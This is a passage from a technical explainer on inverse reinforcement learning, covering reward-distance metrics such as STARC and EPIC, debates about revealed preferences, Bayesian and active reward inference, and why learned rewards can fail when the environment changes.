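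Skalse and colleagues prove that STARC distances limit regret from both sides. Suppose R₁ is the true reward, R₂ is the learned one, and someone replaces a policy π₁ with a policy π₂ that is at least as good under R₂. The loss under the true reward then satisfies

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂)

for some constant U that does not depend on the two rewards. There is a matching lower bound on the worst such loss, so a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss. Any other distance with both properties agrees with STARC up to constant factors.

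The bound covers any change from one policy to another, not only a change to the best policy. If the true rewards for coffee, tea and water are 2, 1 and 0, and the learned rewards are 2, 0 and 1, then fully optimising the learned reward loses nothing, because coffee is best under both. But the learned reward rates water the same as a coin toss between coffee and tea. Replacing the coin toss with water loses 1.5 under the true reward, which is three quarters of the range from best to worst. Such losses matter for systems that improve a policy only part of the way.

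*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) uses STARC to measure the harm from a wrong behavioural model. When the model is correct and is either Boltzmann rationality or maximal causal entropy, unlimited data are enough to recover the policy ordering.

### A distance that ignores the dynamics

Gleave and colleagues had earlier proposed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC) distance. It removes shaping by computing

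C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, S′ and A are states and actions drawn independently from fixed distributions. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two canonical rewards over a chosen sample of steps. For the drinks machine, with all drinks weighted equally, EPIC gives the same distances as STARC.

The two differ when actions have uncertain outcomes. EPIC does not use the dynamics, so it does not remove the effect of redistribution. It gives a positive distance between the commuter's original reward and the version with −10 and −60, although both rank her policies in the same order. That distance is a fault if she will always face the same timetable, but it is useful if the timetable may change, because the two rewards would then have different optimal policies.

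Gleave and colleagues proved that EPIC limits the regret of the best policy for a learned reward R_B, even under unfamiliar dynamics:

regret ≤ 16K‖R_A‖ D(R_A, R_B)/(1 − γ)

Here R_A is the true reward, D is the EPIC distance and K measures how well the sample of steps covers what the best policies do. The bound is very loose. With 32 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a uniform sample, the guaranteed value of K is 4,096, which makes the factor 16K/(1 − γ) about 1.3 million. But the bound still guarantees that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero.

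Skalse and colleagues object that this bound compares the loss with the size of the reward, ‖R_A‖, rather than with the range of returns that policies can achieve. If the rewards are large but all policies do about equally well, a loss can be tiny compared with the rewards and still cover most of that range. They also show that a large EPIC distance does not imply a large loss. Gleave and colleagues had already conceded that no distance could guarantee a large loss in every environment. If each action leads to a random state, for example, all policies may be equally good however much the rewards differ.

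Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance and 0.782 for DARD. DARD comes from *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), which criticises EPIC for evaluating learned rewards on steps where their values are unreliable because the steps are unlike those in the training data. STARC's advantage is moderate, and it applies when the reward will be used under the same dynamics that were used to compute the distance.

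EPIC and STARC distances are harder to compute in large environments. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments. Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance by sampling in a simulated robot-arm task. Their estimate of the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 out of a maximum of 2, although the actual distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the tested rewards in the expected order.

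### What is a true preference?

All these comparisons assume that the demonstrator has a true reward. Economists and philosophers disagree about what that would be.

One answer comes from revealed preference theory, which the economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938 to try to remove unobservable quantities such as utility from economics. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) distinguishes three things: a research programme for deriving utility functions from choices, the claim that choices are the only admissible evidence, and the claim that preferences in economics are only patterns of choice. Under the last claim, saying that someone prefers tea to coffee means that she would choose tea in some circumstances where coffee is available.

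If a person's preferences are nothing more than the choices they would make, then eliciting those preferences means predicting their choices in every possible situation. Economists do something similar when they fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict choices from other sets of options. Imitation requires correct predictions only in the situations the learner will meet.

The opposing view is that preferences are mental states, which behaviour can misrepresent. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whose position Beck discusses, holds that they are "total subjective comparative evaluations", meaning that a person ranks the options in light of everything she considers relevant. Her choices then depend on her beliefs as well as her ranking. Beck repeats an example in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado cream. Someone who infers that Sam likes wasabi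 will predict Sam's next meal badly. *Private and Public Preferences* gives the example of a man who joins a riot against the government. He evidently prefers rioting to not rioting, but he may have joined only because he thinks it is dangerous to stay on the sidelines, and may not want a change of government at all.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, replies that the argument from beliefs shows only that the theory needs a "limited mentalism" about options, meaning that the analyst has to describe the options as the person sees them. On this description, Sam chose what looked like avocado cream, and the preference itself can still be a pattern of choice. This reply seems right, but it implies that an IRL algorithm would need data on the demonstrator's beliefs as well as their actions, and data on beliefs are usually missing.

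Thoma has also argued that the preferences in economic models are too detailed to be ordinary mental states. Someone drinks coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A consistent ranking has to treat "tea before a meeting" and "tea on a quiet day" as different options, and people seldom form attitudes that specific. Beck disagrees, and argues that an economist can identify a preference by its causal role, which is how it combines with beliefs to produce choices, without knowing how the mind carries out that role. He also sets out the objection that a pattern of choice cannot explain the choices it consists of.

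More observations would settle many of these cases on either view. The rioter would stay at home if it were safe, and Sam would refuse a second spoonful. The two views disagree when someone makes the same mistake everywhere. Suppose a woman always accepts a late coffee and always wishes afterwards that she hadn't. A reward that makes late coffee attractive predicts her choices perfectly, so it is correct on the revealed-preference view. But if preferences are mental states, it may be the opposite of what she prefers. This difference matters to an analyst who wants to know what would make her better off, as in the Danish car tax case, but not to one who only wants to predict her behaviour.

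### Testing an inferred reward when the truth is hidden

Researchers can avoid the problem of hidden preferences by using *synthetic demonstrators*. They choose a reward, simulate an agent that pursues it, and compare the inferred reward with the one they chose. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distances such as EPIC and STARC when the true reward is available, because these distances don't require training a policy.

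Gleave and colleagues ran such a test in a simulated maze, where an agent had to get around a wall to reach a goal. They used the true reward to generate data for four learning methods. Two of these were versions of adversarial IRL, a relative of GAIL. They also built a deceptive reward called Mirage by hand. It equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. They then trained new policies on each reward and scored them by the true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better. The EPIC distances depend on which steps they sampled:

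| Reward | EPIC distance, random exploration | EPIC distance, random and expert mixed | True return of new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.04 | 0.03 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.07 | 0.06 | −5.6 |
| Adversarial IRL, states only | 0.57 | 0.40 | −27.3 |
| Adversarial IRL, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.89 | −30.7 |
| Mirage | 0.02 | 0.40 | −30.4 |

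Adversarial IRL trains a policy alongside its reward. The policies it trained scored −5.4 and −5.1, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. So the method succeeded at imitation, but its rewards were useless for training a new agent, even in the same maze.

EPIC distance does not always predict performance this well. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) studied methods that repeatedly revise a reward to get better behaviour from simulated robots. The policies improved, but the rewards did not get closer to the reference reward. The correlation between EPIC distance and the ranking of scores within a task was −0.08 on one set of tasks and 0.08 on another. This is no problem for someone who only wants a capable robot, but it means that good performance is weak evidence that a reward is the intended one.

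Synthetic demonstrators usually behave exactly as the behavioural model assumes, as in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that human data differs observably from data simulated under the standard assumptions, so a method that passes tests on synthetic demonstrators may still fail on people.

With real demonstrators, researchers can test an inferred reward on *held-out situations*. They infer the reward from some of the recorded behaviour and check whether it predicts the rest. If preferences are only patterns of choice, this is the right kind of test, and its only weakness is that it covers too few situations. Optimising the reward makes this weakness worse, because the new policy may reach situations that neither the demonstrations nor the test covered. For example, the Mirage reward's EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.00005 on steps sampled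 from the expert alone. Mixing expert and random behaviour revealed the difference, because the sample then included steps on the far side of the wall.

Another way to check an inferred reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. This will find some errors that prediction misses, but it takes a lot of computation. Gleave and colleagues also point out that a correct reward can look bad if the training fails, and a wrong one can look good if it has the same best policy as the correct reward in the test environment.

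*Asking the person* can reveal preferences that behaviour does not. The commuter's behaviour on her usual route fits both the reward of −20 for the first leg and the version with −10 and −60, but she could say whether arriving late bothers her beyond the lost time. She could also say whether she took the slow train by mistake. However, people may not know the answer, as Abbeel and Ng found with driving. If Thoma is right about detailed preferences, a question may also prompt someone to form an attitude she did not already have. Answers are also behaviour, so the researcher needs a model of how they depend on preferences.

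*Inspecting the learned reward* can reveal absurdities, such as a bonus for hitting pedestrians, before anyone trains a policy on it. But equivalent rewards can look very different, like the two versions of the commuter's reward, where one penalizes the second leg by 20 minutes and the other doesn't penalize it at all. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) suggests searching through the shaped versions of a reward for one that is easier to read. The method represents the potential Φ as a neural network and adjusts it to make the reward simpler by some chosen measure. Adjusting Φ doesn't change how the reward ranks policies. A simple reward may still be wrong, though, and a reader is likely to notice only errors that conflict with what they already believe about the demonstrator.

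Gleave and colleagues also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods or from different data. If many of the rewards are close together, they are more likely to be correct. This comparison takes little computation and doesn't require knowing the true reward, but the methods need to differ in their assumptions about behaviour, because methods that share a false assumption can all produce the same wrong reward.

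## How does the purpose change which reward to report and which demonstrations to request?

Behaviour usually fits many rewards, and a learner with limited data cannot tell which one is correct. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced, gives each reward a probability. The learner's purpose then determines how to turn these probabilities into a single reward or policy, and which demonstrations to request next.

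### A probability for every reward

The analyst starts with a *prior* P(R), a probability distribution over reward functions before she sees any behaviour. If she knows only the range of possible rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating every value in it as equally likely. If most states probably don't matter, a prior concentrated around zero is better. For a task with a goal, they suggest a prior that puts each state's reward near the top or bottom of the range. In a simulated adventure game, they used a prior that links similar situations because, for example, a locked door makes no difference once the player has the treasure.

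The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed behaviour under a given reward, and it comes from the behavioural model. For a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a record D of states sᵢ and actions aᵢ, it is

P(D | R) = Πᵢ exp(βQ⋆(sᵢ, aᵢ)) / Σ_b exp(βQ⋆(sᵢ, b))

where Q⋆ is computed for the reward R. Bayes' theorem then gives the *posterior*, the probability of each reward after seeing the behaviour:

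P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) P(R)

Ramachandran and Amir's formula treats the denominator of the likelihood as a constant, although it depends on the reward. Adding the same positive number to every state's reward therefore makes the reward look more probable, even though it doesn't change the demonstrator's choices. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis call the formula "ad hoc" and use the full Boltzmann rule. They also put a prior on β for cases where the analyst doesn't know how reliable the demonstrator is.

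The posterior rarely has a simple form, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it by sampling. Their algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk over a grid of reward functions. At each step it picks a neighbouring reward and moves there with probability min(1, P(new)/P(old)), so it always accepts a more probable reward and sometimes accepts a less probable one. In the long run it visits each reward in proportion to its posterior probability. Finding Q⋆ takes a lot of computation because it means solving the whole decision problem again for each new reward. PolicyWalk saves time by keeping the current best policy and revising it only when the new reward makes some other action better.

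### Different losses give different answers

To get a single answer from the posterior, the analyst chooses a loss function and reports the answer with the lowest expected loss. Ramachandran and Amir did this for both imitation and learning preferences.

When the aim is to learn the reward, a common loss is the squared error. If R̄ is the mean of the posterior and R̂ is the reported reward, then

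E‖R − R̂‖² = E‖R − R̄‖² + ‖R̄ − R̂‖²

Only the last term depends on R̂, and it is zero when R̂ = R̄, so the best report is the mean. If the loss is absolute error instead, the best report sets each entry of the reward to its median.

When the aim is to perform well, the loss is regret. The expected return J_R(π) of a fixed policy π is linear in the reward R, so averaging it over the posterior gives the policy's return under the mean reward:

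E[regret of π] = E[max J_R] − E[J_R(π)] = E[max J_R] − J_R̄(π)

The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the lowest expected regret is the best policy for the mean reward.

Suppose a hotel robot has to bring a guest either regular coffee or decaf. Her earlier behaviour leaves a 60% probability that she slightly prefers regular, with rewards of 1 for regular and 0 for decaf, and a 40% probability that caffeine makes her ill, with rewards of 0 and 4. The mean reward is (0.6, 1.6). Bringing regular has an expected regret of 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, and bringing decaf has an expected regret of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The right answer depends on what the designer wants:

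| Aim | Reported reward | Drink | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable reward | (1, 0) | Regular | 1.6 |
| Smallest squared error | (0.6, 1.6) | Decaf | 0.6 |
| Smallest absolute error | (1, 0) | Regular | 1.6 |
| Smallest expected regret | None needed | Decaf | 0.6 |
| Copy of her predicted choices | None needed | Regular 60% of the time | 1.2 |

The last row assumes the guest always chooses what she prefers, so she would pick regular with probability 0.6. A robot that copies these probabilities has twice the expected regret of one that always brings decaf. If the designer instead wants to match her choice as often as possible, the robot should always bring regular, which matches 60% of the time, compared with 52% for copying the probabilities.

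The mean reward is the right basis for choosing the drink, but it describes the guest as someone who mildly prefers decaf, a preference with zero probability under the posterior. To describe her preferences, it is better to report both possibilities with their probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir warn that the most probable reward can be unrepresentative when the posterior has several peaks, but here the mean is unrepresentative too.

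The choice of decaf also depends on the value 4. An optimal guest would make the same choices if her rewards were (0, 1), so her behaviour cannot show how strong her preference is, and the 4 has to come from the prior. If the designer scaled all rewards to the same size before averaging, as STARC does before comparing them, the average would favour regular. Minimising expected regret therefore requires a judgement about how strong her preference would be under each possible reward, which copying does not.

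A designer may also care more about bad outcomes than about the average, in which case the best policy for the mean reward may not be the right one. If the probability of illness were only 10%, regular would have the lower expected regret, 0.4 against 0.9, but decaf would still avoid any chance of losing 4. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) lets the user choose how to weigh the expected return against the average return in the worst cases.

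### The mean or the most probable reward?

Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that the posterior mean averages over infinitely many rewards that conflict with the observed behaviour, so the best policy for the mean may differ from the demonstrator's. They recommend the most probable reward instead, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Their example has five states in a row and γ = 0.9. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the best policy always tries to move right. The analyst sees the demonstrator do this in every state and has to infer the rewards at the two ends. Even with a prior centred on the true values, the best policy for the posterior mean chooses to stay at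 the left end when it is there. With a uniform prior, it also returns there from the second state. The most probable reward gives the correct policy with both priors.

This problem arises because the likelihood allows for mistakes. As Choi and Kim note, the rewards that make a given policy optimal are those that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, so any average of these rewards also makes it optimal. If the analyst knew the whole policy and were certain that the demonstrator never erred, the mean reward would therefore make that policy optimal. It can fail only because a Boltzmann model gives some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator was making mistakes. If demonstrators do make mistakes, departing from their behaviour may improve on it, as it did in Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's experiments.

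Choi and Kim also compared the estimates in simulated grids, using ten recordings of 50 steps each. The table gives results for a 24-by-24 grid with 36 features. It includes maximum entropy IRL and maximum margin planning, neither of which uses a posterior mean. Maximum margin planning searches for a reward that clearly separates the expert from other policies.

| Method | Distance from true weights | Value lost by learned policy |
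|---|---|---|
| Mean, correct Gaussian prior | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Most probable, correct Gaussian prior | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| Mean, uniform prior | 3.27 | 1.38 |
| Most probable, uniform prior | 4.45 | 0.13 |
| Maximum entropy | 6.05 | 0.33 |
| Maximum margin | 0.85 | 10.74 |

The most probable reward is better by both measures with the correct prior but not with the uniform one, although Choi and Kim conclude that it is consistently better. In the four problems where they ran both methods with a uniform prior, the mean was always closer to the true weights, but the most probable reward gave the better policy in three. The maximum margin method came very close to the true weights but had by far the worst policy, which Choi and Kim attribute to the small amount of data. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the purpose, although the distances are Euclidean and so partly reflect the scale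 of the weights.

The most probable reward led to better policies, but this does not contradict the theorem about expected regret. The theorem requires a correct posterior, and here the likelihood allowed for expert mistakes even though the experts followed an optimal policy. Sampling error may also have contributed, because the sampler took much longer to converge than Choi and Kim's gradient method.

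In a simulated car race, both the mean reward and the most probable reward overstated how much the expert valued speed. The true weights were 1 for reaching the goal and 0.1 for driving fast, but the inferred weight for speed was 0.32 with the mean and 0.29 with the most probable reward. The expert reached the goal in 20 steps, while the two learned policies took 33 and 25 steps and spent more time collecting the reward for speed.

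### Which demonstrations are worth requesting?

If the hotel guest always chooses what she prefers, watching her choose once between regular and decaf would reduce the robot's expected regret from 0.6 to zero. *Active* IRL studies which situations a learner should ask the demonstrator to act in. The learner scores each possible request with an *acquisition function* and makes the request with the highest score.

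Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a separate acquisition function for each purpose. Both measure *expected information gain* (EIG), which is how much a new demonstration ζ starting from state s₀ would reduce the learner's uncertainty on average. *Reward-EIG* measures information about the reward:

I(ζ; R | s₀, D)

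*PAC-EIG* measures information about the learner's own mistakes:

I(ζ; C | s₀, D)

C classifies the learner's current choice in each state as correct, approximately correct or wrong relative to each alternative action. A choice is wrong if the alternative is better by at least (1 − γ)ε, because losing less than this at every step adds up to a total loss of less than ε. The aim is a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) policy, meaning one whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

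Suppose the hotel guest may also have to choose between tea and cola. The robot's designer knows that she prefers tea, but the difference in reward is equally likely to be 1 or 3. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, watching her choose between the coffees provides 0.44 bits of information about her reward, compared with 0.07 bits for tea and cola. Under both functions, the robot therefore watches her choose between the coffees first. Once it knows which coffee she wants, PAC-EIG gives it no reason to watch her again, because tea is the right choice whether the difference is 1 or 3. Reward-EIG would have the robot watch her choose between tea and cola many times to find out how much she prefers tea.

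Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, found a large difference of this kind with direct questions. Their program asked whether the reward for an action in a given state was at least some number, and each answer halved the range of possible values. They tested two ways of choosing questions on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. One always asked about the reward with the widest remaining range, and the other also considered how much each reward could affect the learner's regret. With the regret-based questions, the program found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, while 68% of the initial uncertainty about the rewards remained. Asking about the widest range left only 16% of the uncertainty but reduced regret more slowly.

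Bajgar and colleagues tested their functions on demonstrations in random grids, with 16 random seeds per experiment. The two objectives diverged in a 10-by-10 grid with only two possible starting squares. There, a version of PAC-EIG that weights each state by how often the learner's policy visits it was best at reducing regret, reaching zero within 50 requests, each for a single action. Reward-EIG and unweighted PAC-EIG did much worse on regret, so the advantage came partly from giving little weight to states the learner would seldom visit.

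In an 8-by-8 grid where the learner could start anywhere, Reward-EIG and PAC-EIG did about equally well at learning the reward and reducing regret. Nearly every state mattered to the learner, so information about the reward was also information about regret. The purpose should make the most difference when a learner will use only a small part of a large environment, although small grids are limited evidence for that.

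PAC-EIG is also guaranteed to meet the PAC standard eventually. Until some policy meets it, there is always a state where a demonstration is expected to provide at least a fixed amount of information, and the initial uncertainty is finite. The resulting bound on the number of requests is extremely loose, at about 1.5 trillion for 100 states, 4 actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1.

### Uncertainty that is not worth resolving

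Some older acquisition functions measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. Lopes, Melo and Montesano proposed in 2009 that the learner should ask about the state where it is most uncertain about the expert's action probabilities. Bajgar and colleagues give a counterexample with two states, two actions in each and β = 2. In the first state, one action has a reward of 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other has a reward of 1. In the second state, each action independently has a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 and 3 with probability 0.9. The learner knows the best action in the first state but not in the second. The 2009 function still chooses the first state, because it scores that state at 1 bit and the second at 0.86 bits.

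Requesting a demonstration in the first state is a bad choice even for someone who only wants to learn the reward. The expert takes the better action there more than 99.9% of the time whether its reward is 5 or 7, so one more observation provides only about 0.00015 bits about the reward, compared with about 0.085 bits in the second state. The older function counts how many different policies the expert might have, whether or not observing her could distinguish them.

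A 2023 method by Kweon, Hwang and Park has a similar flaw. It requests demonstrations where the expert's actions are hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it in a grid with a "jail" that the agent could not leave. All actions in the jail were equally good, so the expert acted at random there, and the method kept requesting demonstrations from it. The method learned nothing useful, while both of the new functions led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

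Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed a function aimed at performance. Their method, ActiveVaR, samples rewards from the posterior and computes how much the learner's current policy would lose from each starting state under each reward. It then queries the state with the largest loss at a chosen high percentile, such as the 95th. The learner can stop querying when that loss is below a safety threshold in every state. In one of their grids, the learner could not avoid a certain kind of square from any of the rightmost states. ActiveVaR queried one of these states and then a different kind of square, while the method of Lopes and colleagues queried another state next to the unavoidable kind.

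Bajgar and colleagues object to ActiveVaR because the loss from one state may come from a decision made later. For example, a commuter's assistant might have a large possible loss at home only because it doesn't know which train she prefers at the junction, and watching her at home would not reveal that. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong option, and it performed about as well as their own functions in the grid where the learner could start anywhere.

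### Changing the task to learn more

More demonstrations of the same task cannot distinguish between rewards that produce the same behaviour in that task. In Amin, Jiang and Singh's *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a person has a fixed, unknown reward θ that applies to every task, and each task adds a known reward. For a driver, θ might include courtesy to pedestrians, and the task might be to park.

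If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find θ by binary search. Each state offers a choice between staying there forever and moving to a reference state with a reward of zero. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to staying and observes what the person does. Staying means that θ plus the bonus or penalty is at least zero in that state, and leaving means that it is at most zero. Each task halves the range of possible values in every state, so ten tasks narrow a range from −1 to 1 to a width of about 0.002, however many states there are. A researcher could similarly vary the discount on the direct train to find how large it must be for a commuter to take it.

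If the learner cannot choose the tasks, it can still limit its mistakes. Amin, Jiang and Singh's algorithm keeps a set of possible rewards and acts on the one at the centre. When its policy loses more than ε, the person demonstrates the right behaviour, which rules out about half of the set. For a reward with d unknown numbers, the total number of mistakes is at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε)

This is about 1,065 for d = 10 and ε = 0.1, even if an opponent picks the tasks. But the learner may never find θ. If the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration forever without making a mistake or learning anything more. Amin, Jiang and Singh show that the learner does know θ to within ε once no possible task could cause it to make another mistake, but it cannot ensure that it reaches that point when it doesn't choose the tasks.

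Both results assume that the person always demonstrates optimal behaviour, so one mistake could send the binary search into the wrong half of the range. The method also requires much control over the tasks. Other work, such as *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), lets the learner choose among environments to find a reward that transfers to new ones. None of these methods relies on the demonstrator choosing demonstrations to teach the learner.

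### Posteriors for larger problems

Sampling methods such as PolicyWalk are too slow for large problems, so most of the active methods above have been limited to small ones. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a faster method called QVIRL. It trains a neural network to represent a probability distribution over Q⋆ instead of sampling rewards. Computing Q⋆ from a reward requires solving the decision problem, but going the other way takes one step:

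R(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − γE[max_b Q⋆(s′, b)]

The researchers tested QVIRL on 100 random grids, with five short demonstrations in each. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward 90% of the time, compared with only 52% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method. AVRIL's overconfidence also hurt its choice of demonstrations to request. Its progress stalled after ten requests, while QVIRL did nearly as well as a slow sampling method used as a reference.

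They also compared the best policy for the average reward with a cautious policy that maximises the average return over the worst 10% of possible rewards. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100 under the true reward, the reference method's cautious policy raised the worst-case average from 60 to 62 and lowered the expected return from 112 to 108. With QVIRL's posterior, the cautious policy raised the worst-case average by less than 1 point and lowered the expected return by 17. Caution therefore reduces the expected return much more when the posterior represents unlikely rewards poorly.

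QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from the screen image. It scored 19.7 at Pong and 701 at Space Invaders, while a leading imitation method that doesn't estimate uncertainty scored 20.0 and 740. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, QVIRL learned much faster when it chose demonstrations by Reward-EIG or ActiveVaR than when it chose them at random. These larger tests measured the learned policy's score and how well it predicted the expert's actions, so they are evidence of good imitation. The only evidence that QVIRL's probabilities for the reward are accurate comes from small grids, where the simulated demonstrators followed the assumed behavioural model.

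## Why can a reward that reproduces behaviour fail in a new environment?

Behaviour in one environment shows which actions a demonstrator prefers there, but often not why she prefers them. Suppose a woman can go through the left door into a room with a prize worth 1 to her, or through the right door into an empty room. She goes left. An IRL algorithm infers a reward of 0 for going left, −1 for going right and 0 for being in either room. A robot that optimises this reward also goes left, reproducing her behaviour. Then someone swaps the rooms. Going right is now best under her true reward, but the robot still goes left and misses the prize.

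| Door | Return under the true reward | Return under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left, original rooms | 1 | 0 |
| Right, original rooms | 0 | −1 |
| Left, rooms swapped | 0 | 0 |
| Right, rooms swapped | 1 | −1 |

With the original rooms, every policy's return is 1 lower under the learned reward than under the true one. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, so the error is harmless to anyone who wants to copy the woman or choose well in the same hall. More data from that hall would not reveal the error.

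The learned reward is a shaped version of the true reward, with a potential Φ of 1 in the hall and the prize room and 0 in the empty room. Shaping preserves the ordering of policies under any dynamics, as long as Φ(s′) depends on the room the agent actually enters. But the learned reward always assigns the prize room's potential to the left door, even if that door leads to a different room.

### What each behavioural model leaves undetermined

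Skalse and Abate showed, for all three standard behavioural models, how much of the reward remains unknown even with unlimited data. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the analyst knows β, the behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and redistribution over successor states. The same is true under maximal causal entropy if the analyst knows α. Under both models, the behaviour also fixes the scale of the reward, because the demonstrator makes fewer mistakes when more reward is at stake. If the woman in the hall has β = 1 and goes left 73% of the time, going left must be worth 1 more to her than going right.

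Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give a formula for the remaining freedom under maximal causal entropy, for rewards that depend only on the state and action. The analyst can pick any number v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward then fits the behaviour:

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

Here v is the demonstrator's value function, the total she expects from each state onwards. The behaviour does not determine v, so its value in each state can be chosen freely. Setting v to zero everywhere gives a reward that only restates the choice probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that many IRL methods in effect make v the same in every state, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator never looks ahead.

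An optimal demonstrator reveals much less. A reward R fits her behaviour if the analyst can find some function ψ(s) such that

E[R(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions she takes and strict inequality for all others. The penalty for going right could then be 0.001 or 1,000. Except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, this is not enough to determine the policy ordering. It does determine the optimal policies, but only if the demonstrator sometimes takes every optimal action. If a commuter always boards the same one of two equally fast trains, an observer can't tell whether she thinks the other is worse.

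### How small a change is enough?

A much smaller change than swapping two rooms can have the same effect. The commuter makes her connection with probability 0.8. Suppose we add 100 to the reward for reaching the junction in time and −400 to the reward for reaching it late. These additions average to zero, so her behaviour fits the new reward as well as the old one. If the probability falls by one percentage point, to 0.79, the additions average −5. Changing trains is then worth −46.3 under the true reward and −51.3 under the altered one. The direct train is worth −50, so the true reward still favours changing trains but the altered one favours the direct train.

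Skalse and Abate prove that if the dynamics differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the old behaviour equally well can be at the maximum STARC distance of 1 under the new dynamics. They prove the same for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions don't affect what happens next.

These examples are worst cases. A prior concentrated around zero would make rewards of 100 and −400 for catching or missing a train very improbable. But a prior would not help much with the two doors, because disliking the right door seems no stranger than liking the room behind the left one.

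### Separating the reward from the dynamics

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed learning the shaping separately and then discarding it. Their method, adversarial IRL (AIRL), alternates between training a classifier and a policy, as GAIL does. Here the classifier D estimates the probability that a step came from the expert, and it has a special form:

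D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The user keeps g as the reward, and the potential h accounts for the shaping. The policy's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a | s), so the policy maximises f plus an entropy bonus. When the policy matches the expert's policy, D is ½ everywhere and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

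If f could be any function of the state and action, the method would stop at a reward of −0.31 for the left door and −1.31 for the right, which has the same flaw as the reward that failed when the rooms were swapped. But g depends only on the state, so it is the same for both doors. The difference has to come from h, which must be 1 higher in the prize room than in the empty one. There is nothing to choose inside a room, so f is zero there, and g must also be 1 higher in the prize room. A robot that optimises g goes to the prize wherever the prize is. The reward for standing in the hall remains undetermined, but this does no harm because everyone starts there.

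Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, the expert fits the maximal-causal-entropy model and all states are linked. Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. The linking condition rules out, for example, a worker who alternates between day and night shifts whatever she does. Adding a bonus to every day shift and subtracting a suitable amount from every night shift would not change her behaviour, so we can't infer from it which shifts she likes.

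Cao and colleagues found that linked states are not enough on their own to identify the reward. If only one action is available, every state may be linked to every other, but the expert never makes a choice, so its behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. They show that linked states are sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state offers enough different actions to tell its possible successors apart.

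Fu and colleagues learned rewards from an expert in a small maze where the way to the goal led around the left side of a wall. They then moved the wall so that the way led around the right, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Only policies trained on AIRL's state-only reward reached the goal consistently. The rewards that could depend on actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, and they then shrank and disabled two of its legs. A policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward. The policy that GAIL had learned for the intact robot scored −59.

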